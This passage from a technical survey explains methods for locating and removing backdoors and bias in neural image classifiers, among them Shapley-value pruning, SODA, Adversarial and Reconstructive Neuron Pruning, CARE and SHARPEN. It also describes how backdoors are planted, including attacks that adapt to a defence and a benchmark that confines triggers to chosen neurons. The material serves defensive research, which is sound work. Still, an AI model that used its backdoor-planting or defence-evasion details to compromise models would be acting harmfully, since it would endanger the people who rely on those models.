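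The first of two shortcuts that Ghorbani and Zou add is truncation. Once enough filters are missing, the network stops working and further removals change almost nothing, so the algorithm skips the remaining removals in that order. This reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten.

The second shortcut comes from multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines without wasting too many plays on the others. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value. After each round, it continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the current k-th largest value, where k is the number of important filters wanted (100 in these experiments). Once a filter's interval lies wholly above or below that value, its exact score no longer matters. The search ends when there are no filters left to sample.

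On SqueezeNet, a compact classifier with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit version needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling. This is still a lot of computation, since even 5,000 samples for every filter would mean about 15 million evaluations of the network before truncation, each on a batch of images.

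The results suggest that a few filters matter far more than the rest. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values from Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, its accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. They also looked for filters that mattered for one class, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the network's ability to recognise the class more than removing those ranked highest by single ablation.

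Ghorbani and Zou's bias experiment used a SqueezeNet that classified faces as male or female. They trained it on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and it was 98.0% accurate on CelebA test images. On PPB, a dataset that represents black women, black men, white women and white men equally, its average accuracy was 84.9%, and its accuracy for black women was only 54.7%, close to chance. They used accuracy on PPB as V and looked for the filters with the most negative values, because the network did better on these faces without them. Silencing those filters raised average accuracy on PPB to 91.7% and accuracy for black women to 81.9%, with only a small loss on CelebA.

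The result is impressive because the network needed no retraining. But V was average accuracy, and the same gain could have come from improving results equally for every group, which would have left the gap between them unchanged. The gap narrowed here because the network had been doing so badly on black women. To be sure of reducing the gap, V would have to measure the gap itself.

### Shapley values for pruning backdoors

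*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) uses the attack success rate as V. Its method, ShapPruning, first reconstructs a trigger for each class, much as Neural Cleanse does. It adds the suspicious trigger to clean images, estimates each neuron's Shapley value from about 50 orders, and prunes the neurons with the highest values. It then fine-tunes the network on the available clean images, one per class in the main experiments.

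Fifty orders are very few, so ShapPruning concentrates them on the neurons most likely to matter. After some random orders, it starts placing the neurons with the highest current estimates near the front, while still picking others with some probability ε. It also stops an order when the attack success rate falls below a threshold, for example 20%. It then discards the remaining neurons' contributions rather than counting them as zero, because zeros would lower the average of any important neuron that happened to come late.

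Discarding these contributions changes what the method estimates. When either A or B is enough for the backdoor, both still average 1/2 over random orders. When the backdoor needs both, removing one ends the attack and the method discards the other's contribution, so each scores 1. These scores are no longer Shapley values, but they may guide pruning better, since removing either neuron would be enough. Moving some neurons to the front biases the estimates further, though the ranking matters more to a defender than the exact values.

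Guan and colleagues checked the ranking against a reference computed from 5,000 orders. With 50 orders, 46 of the method's top 50 neurons were among the reference's top 70, compared with 27 for Ghorbani and Zou's bandit algorithm on the same budget. Guan and colleagues attribute the lower count to the bandit algorithm's overly cautious confidence intervals, which are useful when the algorithm has time to finish but rule out hardly any neurons with so few samples.

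Pruning about 1% of the neurons removed the backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.57% to 0.06%, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 85.63%. The largest accuracy drop in the ten cases was almost 3 points, in a ResNet-18 that classifies traffic signs. The method also removed a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image and one whose trigger varied between images. The reconstructed triggers often differed from the real ones in shape and colour, but repairs based on the real trigger worked only slightly better. The scores therefore seem to be useful even when the trigger is imperfect, at least in these networks. Because the networks were also fine-tuned, it is again hard to attribute the results to pruning alone, although the fine-tuning used only ten images, far fewer than in Fine-Pruning. Guan and colleagues timed the method on a traffic-sign network, where trigger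 inversion took 671 seconds and scoring took another 586.

A neuron can matter for both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy, in which case pruning it lowers accuracy. For defenders with no clean images, ShapPruning reconstructs images from the network and computes two Shapley values for each neuron, one for attack success and one for accuracy. It prunes neurons that score high on the first and low on the second. This version reduced the success rate of a CIFAR-10 backdoor from 100% to 0.90%, and accuracy fell from 86.51% to 83.04%. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) also uses Shapley values to locate backdoor neurons. Like ShapPruning, it abandons an order of removal when performance falls below a threshold, because removing only a few neurons brings both accuracy and attack success close to zero.

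### Estimating contributions from gradients

Ablation and Shapley sampling both have to run the network again for each neuron they change. Gradients offer a shortcut. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative of V with respect to every activation, which shows how V responds to a very small change in each neuron. Extending this slope as a straight line down to zero gives a first-order estimate of the effect of ablation:

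V(N) − V(N without i) ≈ a_i · ∂V/∂a_i,

where a_i is the neuron's activation. This score, activation times gradient, is accurate if V changes roughly linearly as the activation falls to zero. It can be badly wrong if V levels off. Suppose V = min(1, a_A + a_B), so that more activation has no further effect once the total reaches 1. With a_A = 2 and a_B = 0, ablating A reduces V from 1 to 0. But the gradient at this point is zero, so A's estimated contribution is also zero.

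Even an accurate estimate of ablation can miss redundant neurons, as ablation itself does. With a_A = a_B = 1, either neuron alone is enough to bring V to 1, so removing one leaves V unchanged. Single ablation therefore gives both neurons a score of 0, and so does activation times gradient.

Integrated gradients deals with both problems by averaging the gradient along a path. Instead of measuring the slope only at the actual activations, it scales all of them up together from zero:

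IG_i = a_i · ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂a_i (t·a) dt.

Here a is the vector of all activations in the layer, and t runs from 0 to 1. In the example with a_A = a_B = 1, the gradient is 1 until t reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so each neuron gets 1/2. Averaging the gradient over a few dozen values of t approximates the integral, and each value takes one forward and one backward pass. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of neurons in the layer.

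The result matches the Shapley value in this example, but not always. If V = min(1, 2a_A + a_B) and both activations are 1, either neuron alone is still enough to bring V to 1, and both Shapley values are still 1/2. Integrated gradients gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, because A's activation has twice the weight of B's.

Gradient methods also require a measure that changes smoothly. The attack success rate changes only when the network assigns an image to a different class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient method has to use something like the network's score for the target class instead. Ablation and Shapley sampling work with any measure a program can compute.

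Ghorbani and Zou compared Neuron Shapley with neuron conductance, an extension of integrated gradients to hidden neurons. They had to remove twice as many filters to reduce Inception-v3 to random guessing when they chose the filters by conductance. In the face experiment, removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised average accuracy on PPB to 88.7%, while removing many fewer chosen by Neuron Shapley raised it to 91.7%. The two methods used a similar number of passes through the network, so Neuron Shapley's advantage didn't come from extra computation.

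The plain gradient, without the activation or the path, seems to be a poor way to choose neurons. When Sun and colleagues used it in place of CARE's attribution, the repairs reduced the success of three backdoors by about 2%, 11% and 70%. The same search removed nearly all of each backdoor when they applied it to the neurons CARE chose.

### Deep SHAP and the need for a clean copy

Deep SHAP is another way to approximate Shapley values in a single backward pass. It compares each activation with a reference value from ordinary inputs, and replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In the example with a_A = a_B = 1 and reference values of 0, the sum rises by 2 and V rises by 1. The ratio is 1/2, so each neuron receives 1/2, whereas a plain gradient would give both zero.

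SHARPEN, the 2026 method of Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CARE), uses Deep SHAP to narrow the search in two stages. It takes a triggered image and computes how much each activation contributes to a chosen output, once in the faulty network and once in a clean one. For a layer l with M activations, the layer's score is the average difference:

C(l) = (1/M) Σ | S_faulty(a_k) − S_clean(a_k) |,

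where S(a_k) is the Deep SHAP value of activation k. SHARPEN ranks the layers by this score and then, within the most suspicious ones, ranks individual neurons by their own differences. In a convolutional layer, it traces a suspicious activation back to the filter that produced it and to the weights in that filter with the largest effect. Only the selected neurons go on to its weight search.

In a VGG-16 with a *BadNets* backdoor, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores, followed by some of the last convolutional layers. Localisation took 4 to 13 seconds on average for each of the three image classifiers tested. On a VGG-13, choosing the 20 highest-ranked neurons gave the best repairs. Choosing fewer left out some neurons that mattered, and choosing more made the search harder.

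Control experiments support the ranking of neurons. Adjusting the top neurons reduced the success rate of a *BadNets* backdoor by 99.1%, while adjusting random neurons reduced it by 0.5% and adjusting the lowest-ranked ones reduced it by less than 0.1%. For racial bias on the census data, adjusting the top neurons reduced unfairness by 90.8%, but adjusting random neurons also reduced it by 36.4%. CARE's controls had shown a similar contrast between backdoors and bias.

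The backdoor results depend on having a copy of the network from before the attack. Defenders rarely have one, and a defender who did could use it and discard the faulty network. Using this copy also makes the comparison easier than it would be with another clean model. Sun and colleagues trained each network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then for 10 more with poisoned images, so the clean and faulty versions share nearly all of their training. Channel 42 in one therefore has the same origin as channel 42 in the other. In a clean network trained separately, channel 42 might detect something different, and subtracting the two scores would mean little.

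The procedure also starts from triggered images, so the defender would have to know the trigger or reconstruct it. SHARPEN's ranking is therefore useful for studying where an attack changed a network, but its accuracy in these tests is weaker evidence of how well it would work on a suspicious model downloaded from the internet. SHARPEN can also contrast inputs that show a defect with inputs that don't, which is more realistic if the comparison can be made within a single network. Its developers list the computation needed to estimate Shapley values in large foundation models as a current limitation.

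### Looking for a smallest sufficient set

Ranking neurons leaves open how many of them to change. IDNN, a 2024 method that Sun and colleagues used as a baseline for SHARPEN, instead looks for the smallest set of neurons that will remove the defect when their outputs are frozen. Freezing means fixing the outputs at constant values, so that they no longer vary with the input. The goal is to

minimise |S| subject to V(network with S frozen) ≤ τ,

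where τ is the highest level of the unwanted behaviour that the user will accept. No weight search or retraining follows, because the same intervention both identifies the neurons and repairs the network. IDNN's developers applied it to backdoors, unfairness and classes on which a network performs badly.

The smallest set of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor distinguishes the two cases that Shapley values do not. If either A or B is enough for the backdoor, the smallest set is {A, B}. If the backdoor needs both, the smallest set is either {A} or {B}. Two searches could then return different sets and both be right, so a benchmark that accepted only one set would mark a correct result as wrong.

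No search can try every subset of a large network's neurons, so any practical method has to narrow down the candidates first and may miss a smaller set that works. In SHARPEN's fairness tests, IDNN reduced unfairness by 68% on average and lowered accuracy by about 4%.

### Probes, and neurons that clean inputs never activate

Other methods look for responsible neurons with probes, which are usually small models trained to predict something, such as the class, from a network's hidden activations. *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced INNER, which uses probes to estimate each neuron's contribution to a fault and then optimises the selected neurons. A probe can show that a layer contains information about the fault, but the rest of the network may not use that information, so the repair is an important check on the choice of neurons. Chen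 and colleagues report that other repair methods also improved when they reused the neurons INNER had found, which suggests that the choice has some value beyond INNER's own optimiser.

Backdoor neurons are harder to find when the defender's images never activate them. In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied attacks whose trigger is a natural feature of the image. An attacker might label every green car in the training data as a frog, without altering any pixels. Trigger inversion works badly here because green paint has no fixed shape or size, and a small set of clean images may not include a green car.

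Their method, SODA, comes from the lead author of CARE. It changes a neuron's output from x to ax + b and measures the effect on the score y_c of each class c:

attribution of x to class c = | E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x → ax + b)] |.

The experiments used a = b = 1, which adds 1 to the neuron's output. This changes the output even of a neuron that outputs 0 on every clean image, where zeroing would have no effect. SODA also doesn't need to try several values of β, as CARE does. In a layer that feeds directly into the class scores, adding 1 to a neuron's output changes each class's score by exactly the weight that connects them, so the attribution is the size of that weight, whatever images the defender uses.

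SODA compares each class's pattern of attributions with the average pattern for the other classes, and flags a class if the correlation is unusually low. In one digit classifier, the correlation was 0.45 for the target class and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the others. SODA then looks for the class whose clean images give the target class an unusually high score, since these are likely to be the images the attacker relabelled.

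Sun and colleagues tested this on 14 backdoored networks and 7 clean ones. SODA classified all 21 correctly and identified the right pair of classes in every backdoored network. When they replaced its attribution with leave-one-out scores, a form of single ablation, they found only 3 of the 14 backdoors and wrongly flagged a clean network. They believe this happened because clean images did not activate some of the responsible neurons. Single ablation can therefore fail even without redundancy, if the test inputs don't activate the important neurons.

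They also compared the selected neurons with those that stood out on backdoored images but not on clean ones. Without seeing the backdoored images, SODA recovered 90.3% of these neurons on average. It also included 26.7% of the neurons that stood out only on clean images. Neurons that respond to the backdoor may not all cause it, so the repair results are stronger evidence. Adjusting the weights connected to the selected neurons reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 14 networks and lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average.

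All of these results come from the last fully connected layer. In one ResNet-18, analysing that layer took 51 seconds, while a middle layer took 8,200 seconds and a layer near the input took almost 35,000. SODA's method still found the backdoor when applied to the middle layer, but not when applied to the layer near the input. In a second network, it failed on both of these layers. The method is therefore good at finding the neurons through which a backdoor reaches the output, but it doesn't reliably find the earlier neurons that first detect the trigger.

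## Finding neurons by adjusting weights step by step

A defender can also change a network's weights in many small steps and see which neurons stand out as a result. Some methods do this across the whole network, without choosing neurons first. CARE and SHARPEN start with neurons already selected by a score and search for better weights for those neurons alone.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are quiet on clean images. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look instead for neurons whose weights need only a small change to cause errors. They multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its constant b by 1 + ξ, so its output becomes

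φ((1 + δ)·(w·x) + (1 + ξ)·b).

Both δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Within these limits, the method adjusts δ and ξ for all neurons at once to increase the loss on clean images as much as possible.

Wu and Wang tried this on one clean ResNet-18 and two backdoored ones. The backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one for the same budget. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger.

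Suppose that a backdoor neuron's weighted sum w·x is 1.0 on a typical clean image and its constant is −1.1. The total is −0.1, so ReLU outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the total can rise to 1.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.74, and the neuron fires without the trigger. The attacker trained the network to let this signal override the evidence for the correct class, so activating the neuron does more damage than amplifying an ordinary neuron by the same proportion. This method fails if the weighted sum and the constant are both negative, because multiplying by a positive number can't change their signs. The neuron then still outputs zero unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs.

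The method then learns a neuron mask m, with one multiplier between 0 and 1 for each of the n neurons, that keeps the loss low even under the worst perturbation:

min over m in [0, 1]ⁿ of { α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) }.

L is the loss on clean images, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by that neuron's own number. The first term protects clean accuracy, the second penalises sensitivity, and α sets the balance between them. Every mask value starts at 1, and each round has three steps:

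1. Draw a random δ and ξ for every neuron, and compute how the loss on a batch of clean images changes with each of them.
2. Move each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, then cut it back to the allowed range.
3. Compute how the whole objective changes with each mask value, take a small step that lowers it, and cut the result back to between 0 and 1.

The main experiments use ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. If a backdoor neuron's δ starts at 0.1 and the loss rises with δ, step 2 moves δ to 0.5 and then cuts it back to 0.4, making the neuron's weights 1.4 times their original size. If raising the mask value would change the clean loss at a rate of −0.1 and the perturbed loss at a rate of 0.5, the combined rate is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38. With a step size of 0.2, the mask value falls from 1 to 0.924, and further rounds can push it towards zero. For a neuron that the network needs,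 the most harmful perturbation usually shrinks the weights. Raising the mask value would then reduce the loss, so the updates keep it at its maximum of 1.

Wu and Wang ran 2,000 rounds on 500 clean images and pruned the neurons whose mask values ended below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 masks to learn, compared with 11 million weights, which helps explain why 500 images were enough. Each round takes about three forward and backward passes over a batch, regardless of how many neurons the network has. Pruning brought the attack success rate below 1% for five of six attacks without any fine-tuning, so this is better evidence about the chosen neurons than the Fine-Pruning results.

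However, a stronger perturbation does not always find better suspects. Wu and Wang varied the budget and the number of steps used to find the worst perturbation, for a backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern blended into the whole image:

| Budget ε | Perturbation steps per round | Neurons pruned | Attack success rate after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% |
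| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% |

The last setting pruned the most neurons but left nearly a third of the attack working, so it must have selected many of the wrong ones. According to Wu and Wang, this happens because a large budget makes many ordinary neurons sensitive too. Even their clean network contained some sensitive neurons, so a low mask value alone doesn't prove that a neuron belongs to a backdoor.

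The choice of layer to prune also affects both attack success and accuracy. In a four-layer digit classifier, pruning two neurons in the second layer reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left the success rate at 4.42% and lowered accuracy to 92.48%.

### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, begin by making the network forget its ordinary task. Their method also needs only a small set of clean images:

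1. Change all the weights to increase the loss on the clean images, and stop when accuracy is no better than guessing.
2. Freeze the new weights, which are written θ̂ below, and give each channel a multiplier that starts at 1. Adjust only these multipliers to reduce the loss on the same images.
3. Return to the original network and prune the channels whose multipliers fell close to zero.

The second step solves

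min over m in [0, 1]ⁿ of L(m⊙θ̂).

After the first step, the network tends to put every clean image in the attacker's target class. This reveals the target without trigger inversion.

The second step has to be more limited than the first, because if it could also adjust every weight, it would simply undo the first. Li and colleagues believe that limiting it to one multiplier per channel forces the network to reuse backdoor neurons in place of the clean features it has lost, and that these reused neurons end up with low multipliers. A simpler explanation may be that the multipliers start at their maximum, so the second step can only turn channels down. In a network that assigns nearly every input to the target class, turning down the channels that favour that class quickly reduces the loss.

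Whichever explanation is right, the combination seems necessary. When Li and colleagues let both steps change every weight, or limited both to multipliers, the backdoor features hardly changed. Recovery without forgetting first did not lower the attack success rate.

The method often pruned fewer neurons than Adversarial Neuron Pruning for a similar or better result. Against a *BadNets* backdoor in a ResNet-18, it pruned 41 neurons while the older method pruned 94, and both brought the attack success rate below 1%. The largest difference came from an attack that makes the backdoor's internal features overlap with those of ordinary images. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 199 neurons, this attack still worked 74.75% of the time, compared with 1.80% after the new method removed 155. Li and colleagues suspect that perturbing neurons can't separate the two kinds of features when they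 overlap this much.

They also tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker finds the neurons the defence would flag, perturbs them adversarially and then fine-tunes the model on clean images. The resulting backdoor worked 73% of the time before any defence, 18% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and 54% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

Continuing the forgetting step for too long lowered clean accuracy without removing more of the backdoor, possibly because the gradients became so large that the network collapsed. For some attacks, using 10% of the training set as clean data instead of 1% also reduced accuracy after pruning, from nearly 90% to below 30%. Li and colleagues think the method had more chances to prune clean neurons by accident when the trigger covered the whole image. The method also works less well when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data or less, and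 on compact architectures such as EfficientNet.

### How far the weights move during forgetting

The forgetting step may contain enough information without the recovery step. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, a paper from NeurIPS 2024, compared two kinds of forgetting. Clean unlearning increases the loss on clean images, as in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. Poison unlearning increases it on triggered images, which removes the backdoor directly but requires the trigger. For each neuron k, they added up how far its weights moved:

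NWC_k = Σ_i | θ_ki(after) − θ_ki(before) |.

A neuron whose three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.5, the sum of the absolute changes. In four backdoored networks, the neurons whose weights changed most in clean unlearning also tended to change most in poison unlearning. A defender can therefore use clean unlearning, which needs no trigger, to estimate which neurons would change most in poison unlearning.

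This finding is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' account, in which forgetting clean images leaves the backdoor neurons mostly unchanged. Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning mainly increased activations on triggered images and only slightly changed those on clean images. They infer that the stronger backdoor signal drowns out the clean signal and so lowers accuracy. That would also explain why the network ends up predicting the target class.

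Lin and colleagues compared their ranking with the trigger-activated change, which measures how a neuron responds to the real trigger but not how it affects the output. Whatever share of neurons they selected, their ranking overlapped more with the trigger-activated change than did the rankings from Fine-Pruning, Channel Lipschitz Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

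Their repair suggests that a whole neuron may be too large a unit to remove. It selects the 15% of neurons that changed most, then zeroes the most-changed 70% of the weights in that group. Against a *BadNets* backdoor, zeroing whole neurons until the attack stopped working reduced accuracy to 69.5%, while zeroing only the most-changed weights left it at 80.9%. Some of the other weights in those neurons were evidently still useful for ordinary images.

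Fine-tuning then restores most of the lost accuracy, but it can also revive the backdoor. With a blended trigger, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6.39% after ordinary fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues limited the rise to 2.61% by adding a penalty on gradient size to the loss. They did this because they had found that gradients are larger in backdoored networks than in clean ones. The whole procedure was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, probably because the backdoor neurons' weights changed less.

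In the same experiments, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left far more backdoors working than their original papers reported. The networks and attacks differed, but tuning may also have contributed. Li and colleagues adjusted the competing methods for each attack, while Lin and colleagues used the settings that a public benchmark recommends. A defender who can't measure attack success is closer to the position of Lin and colleagues.

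### CL-Guard: protecting the neurons that clean inputs need

A 2026 method reverses the search. Xiao, Huang and colleagues, in *CL-Guard*, identify the neurons that matter for clean predictions and treat all the others as possible suspects. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. In simplified form, the relevance of neuron j is

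R_j = Σ_k (w_jk·a_j / Σ_i w_ik·a_i)·R_k,

where k runs over the neurons of the next layer. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron whose relevance is 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. CL-Guard also subtracts an estimate of the noise in each activation.

For each clean image, CL-Guard gives grade 2 to the top quarter of a layer's neurons, grade 1 to the next quarter and grade 0 to the rest. It combines the grades across each class's images, then gives each neuron its highest grade from any class. About 30% of neurons usually end up with grade 2. CL-Guard tries different random selections of grade 1 neurons to bring the total up to 60% of the network, and keeps the selection that best preserves accuracy.

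Xiao and colleagues recognise that a backdoor neuron may look important for the target class, and they compare classes to prevent this. But taking the highest grade seems to undermine the comparison, because a neuron that matters only for the target class would still get grade 2. Even when the grading works, the other 40% of the network is a very large set of candidates.

Much of CL-Guard's effect therefore comes from the repair. It first trains the network on clean images with the suspected neurons' outputs set to zero. It then trains a sparse network, made of the most important weights, together with the full network. The two share their feature-extracting layers but have separate classifiers, and each learns partly from the other's outputs. This helps the sparse network recover accuracy with few clean images, but makes it difficult to tell which of the original neurons carried the backdoor.

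### Particle swarm optimisation in CARE

CARE takes the neurons with the highest causal attributions and searches for new values for their weights. It doesn't use gradients, so the objective can include the attack success rate directly. Sun and colleagues minimise

fitness = (1 − α)·UB + α·(1 − accuracy),

where UB is the amount of undesirable behaviour. For a backdoor, this is the attack success rate, and for unfairness it is the individual measure, the share of sampled pairs that receive different predictions.

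In the census example, α was 0.8, so losing one percentage point of accuracy counted as much as adding four points of unfairness. A repair that lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% would improve the fitness only if the share of pairs treated differently fell by more than eight points.

Particle swarm optimisation keeps a group of candidate repairs, called particles. Each particle has a position x, which lists a value for every weight in the chosen neurons, and a velocity v. It remembers the best position p that it has found, and all particles know the best position g that any of them has found. Each iteration updates every particle by

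v ← ωv + R(0, c₁)·(p − x) + R(0, c₂)·(g − x)

x ← x + v,

where R(0, c) is a random number between 0 and c. The first term keeps the particle moving in the same direction, and the other two pull it towards the best positions. Suppose that one weight is 0.5 and its velocity is zero, the particle's own best value is 0.4, and the group's best is 0.1. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.3, the new velocity is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.14, and the weight becomes 0.36.

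According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. If so, every term in the first equation would be zero and no particle would ever move, so the program presumably adds some random variation at the start.

The search tests the network once for each particle in each iteration, so CARE's 20 particles and limit of 100 iterations allowed up to 2,000 evaluations. It stopped earlier if it met the target or went 10 iterations without improvement. The census search stopped after 17 iterations, or about 340 evaluations, and had found its best repair by about the seventh iteration. If each evaluation used 1,000 inputs, the census search would take about 340,000 forward passes, and a full 100-iteration search would take two million.

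The choice of α mattered more for unfairness than for backdoors. In a network trained on bank marketing data, the gap between age groups was 0.1 percentage points with α = 0.1 but 3.68 points with α = 0.9. In three backdoored image classifiers, accuracy fell by less than one point at every value of α. Removing a backdoor seems to conflict less with ordinary accuracy than narrowing a gap between groups does.

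### CMA-ES in SHARPEN

A good repair may require changing several weights together. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal on clean images but differ when the trigger is present. Raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 leaves every clean output unchanged but alters the response to the trigger. Changing either weight alone would disturb the clean outputs.

SHARPEN uses a search that can learn such relationships, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws a population of λ candidate changes δ from a normal distribution,

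δ ~ N(μ, s²C),

and evaluates each one. It then moves the centre μ towards the best candidates, adjusts the overall step size s, and updates the covariance matrix C, which records the directions in which good candidates tend to lie. In the example, the matrix would learn that increases in w₁ should accompany decreases in w₂. Sun and colleagues chose it over particle swarm optimisation because the latter often has difficulty with weights that depend on each other.

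The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

D(δ) = w_pro·L_pro/L_pro(0) + w_acc·L_acc + w_act·L_act/L_act(0) + w_reg·‖δ‖².

L_pro measures the defect, and L_acc is the drop in clean accuracy, or zero if accuracy improves. L_act measures how far the repaired network's activations on faulty inputs are from the original network's activations on benign ones. The last term discourages large changes. Dividing L_pro and L_act by their values before the repair puts them on comparable scales.

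For backdoors, L_pro itself combines clean accuracy, with a coefficient of 40, and the attack success rate, with a coefficient of 5. L_acc has a further coefficient of 20, so the search strongly emphasizes accuracy. This is reasonable when a few network weights control the backdoor, but it could stop the search from finding a repair when the backdoor and the main task are closely connected.

With a fixed limit of N evaluations, CMA-ES runs for N/λ generations, where λ is the number of candidates per generation. A limit of 2,000 allows 100 generations of 20 candidates or 20 generations of 100. Larger populations sample each region more thoroughly but leave fewer generations in which to adapt the search distribution.

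The size of the covariance matrix is also why SHARPEN needs to narrow the search first. For d weights, the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 different entries. Twenty neurons with 512 incoming weights each would have 10,240 weights in total, and their matrix would have about 52 million different entries. In convolutional layers, SHARPEN keeps the matrix smaller by selecting only the most influential weights within a filter. Sun and colleagues found that the number of neurons selected had little effect on running time, because the forward passes took most of the time. That probably wouldn't be true with a full covariance matrix over a much larger set of weights.

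### AI-Lancet: reversing signs instead of searching

AI-Lancet finds the neurons behind an error without a weight search. According to *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024), it finds the part of a misclassified image that caused the error and removes it to create a second image. It compares the network's features on the two images, estimates which neurons produce the difference, and ablates them progressively to find the responsible ones. It then either fine-tunes these neurons, which needs extra training examples, or reverses the sign of their values, which needs none.

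Reversing the sign makes a neuron that contributed +2 to the wrong class contribute −2. If the neuron also contributes to correct answers, that contribution changes by twice as much as it would if the neuron were set to zero. This may be one reason why, in the SHARPEN experiments, AI-Lancet completely removed a *BadNets* backdoor from a VGG-13 but reduced the model's accuracy by about 72%.

### Explaining a fault and repairing it

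A contribution score gives evidence about each neuron that anyone with the same test images can check, such as how much the attack success rate drops when that neuron is switched off. A mask value of 0.1 doesn't on its own show a neuron's individual effect, because it depends on the other masks and the search settings. Two runs might suppress different neurons and both produce a working repair.

Searching for new weights reveals even less about where the fault was. In the image classifiers, CARE removed the backdoors by adjusting only the fully connected layers. Filters in earlier layers may still have detected the trigger afterwards, even though the later layers no longer acted on it. This may not matter to a defender who only needs a safe model, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what the attacker changed. It might also matter if further training reconnected those filters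 to the output.

The choice of neurons can still matter more than the choice of search. When Sun and colleagues replaced CMA-ES in SHARPEN with RACOS, a search that samples from progressively smaller regions, unfairness fell by 87% on average instead of 78%, though accuracy fell by 3.0% instead of 1.8%. They conclude that locating the neurons well made both repairs possible. But they tested this only on unfairness, and adjusting random neurons had also reduced unfairness in their earlier control experiment.

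A defender could find out which adjustments a successful repair depends on by restoring one neuron's original weights at a time and measuring the defect after each change. This takes one evaluation per adjusted neuron, so the 13 neurons in the census network would add 13 evaluations to the search's 340. Like single ablation, however, this method would miss adjustments that can substitute for each other.

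## Accuracy and running time measured side by side

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the methods, and each group chose its own networks, attacks and settings. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the papers almost never report running time. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. Abad, Krček and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which the same defence often worked well in one setup and badly in another.

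A fair test of localisation needs a common setup and networks where the experimenter knows which neurons carry the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning doesn't provide such networks, because training can change every neuron.

### Planting backdoors in known neurons

Xiao and colleagues built the BDefects4NN database to solve this problem. They started with clean image classifiers, chose some neurons in every layer except the last, and tried to confine a backdoor to them. For three of their four attacks, they trained the network on poisoned images but allowed only the chosen neurons and the final classification layer to change. The fourth, SRA, trains a small separate network to recognise the trigger, copies it into the chosen neurons, and cuts their connections to the rest.

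The planted sets came in four sizes: one or two neurons per layer, 5% of each layer, 10% and 20%. To include both important and unimportant neurons, the researchers ranked each layer's neurons by their contribution to clean predictions and worked down the list. For the 5% size, they planted one backdoor in the top 5%, another in the next 5%, and so on. This gave 55 sets for each network. With four architectures, three datasets and four attacks, they made 2,640 attempts and kept the 1,654 networks that met their threshold for the planted neurons' effect on the backdoor.

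In these networks, silencing the planted neurons lowered the attack success rate by 88.8 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 10.1 points. The labels are therefore good but imperfect. The three poisoning attacks also changed the final layer, which isn't covered by the labels. The backdoors needed some of the other neurons too. In the traffic-sign networks, silencing everything except the planted neurons lowered the success of the poisoning attacks by 71 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this drop to the network losing its ability to recognise images at all.

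They measure localisation with a weighted Jaccard index. If F is the set of planted neurons and L is the set that a method names, then

overlap = |F| · (Σ r_i over neurons in both F and L) / |F ∪ L|,

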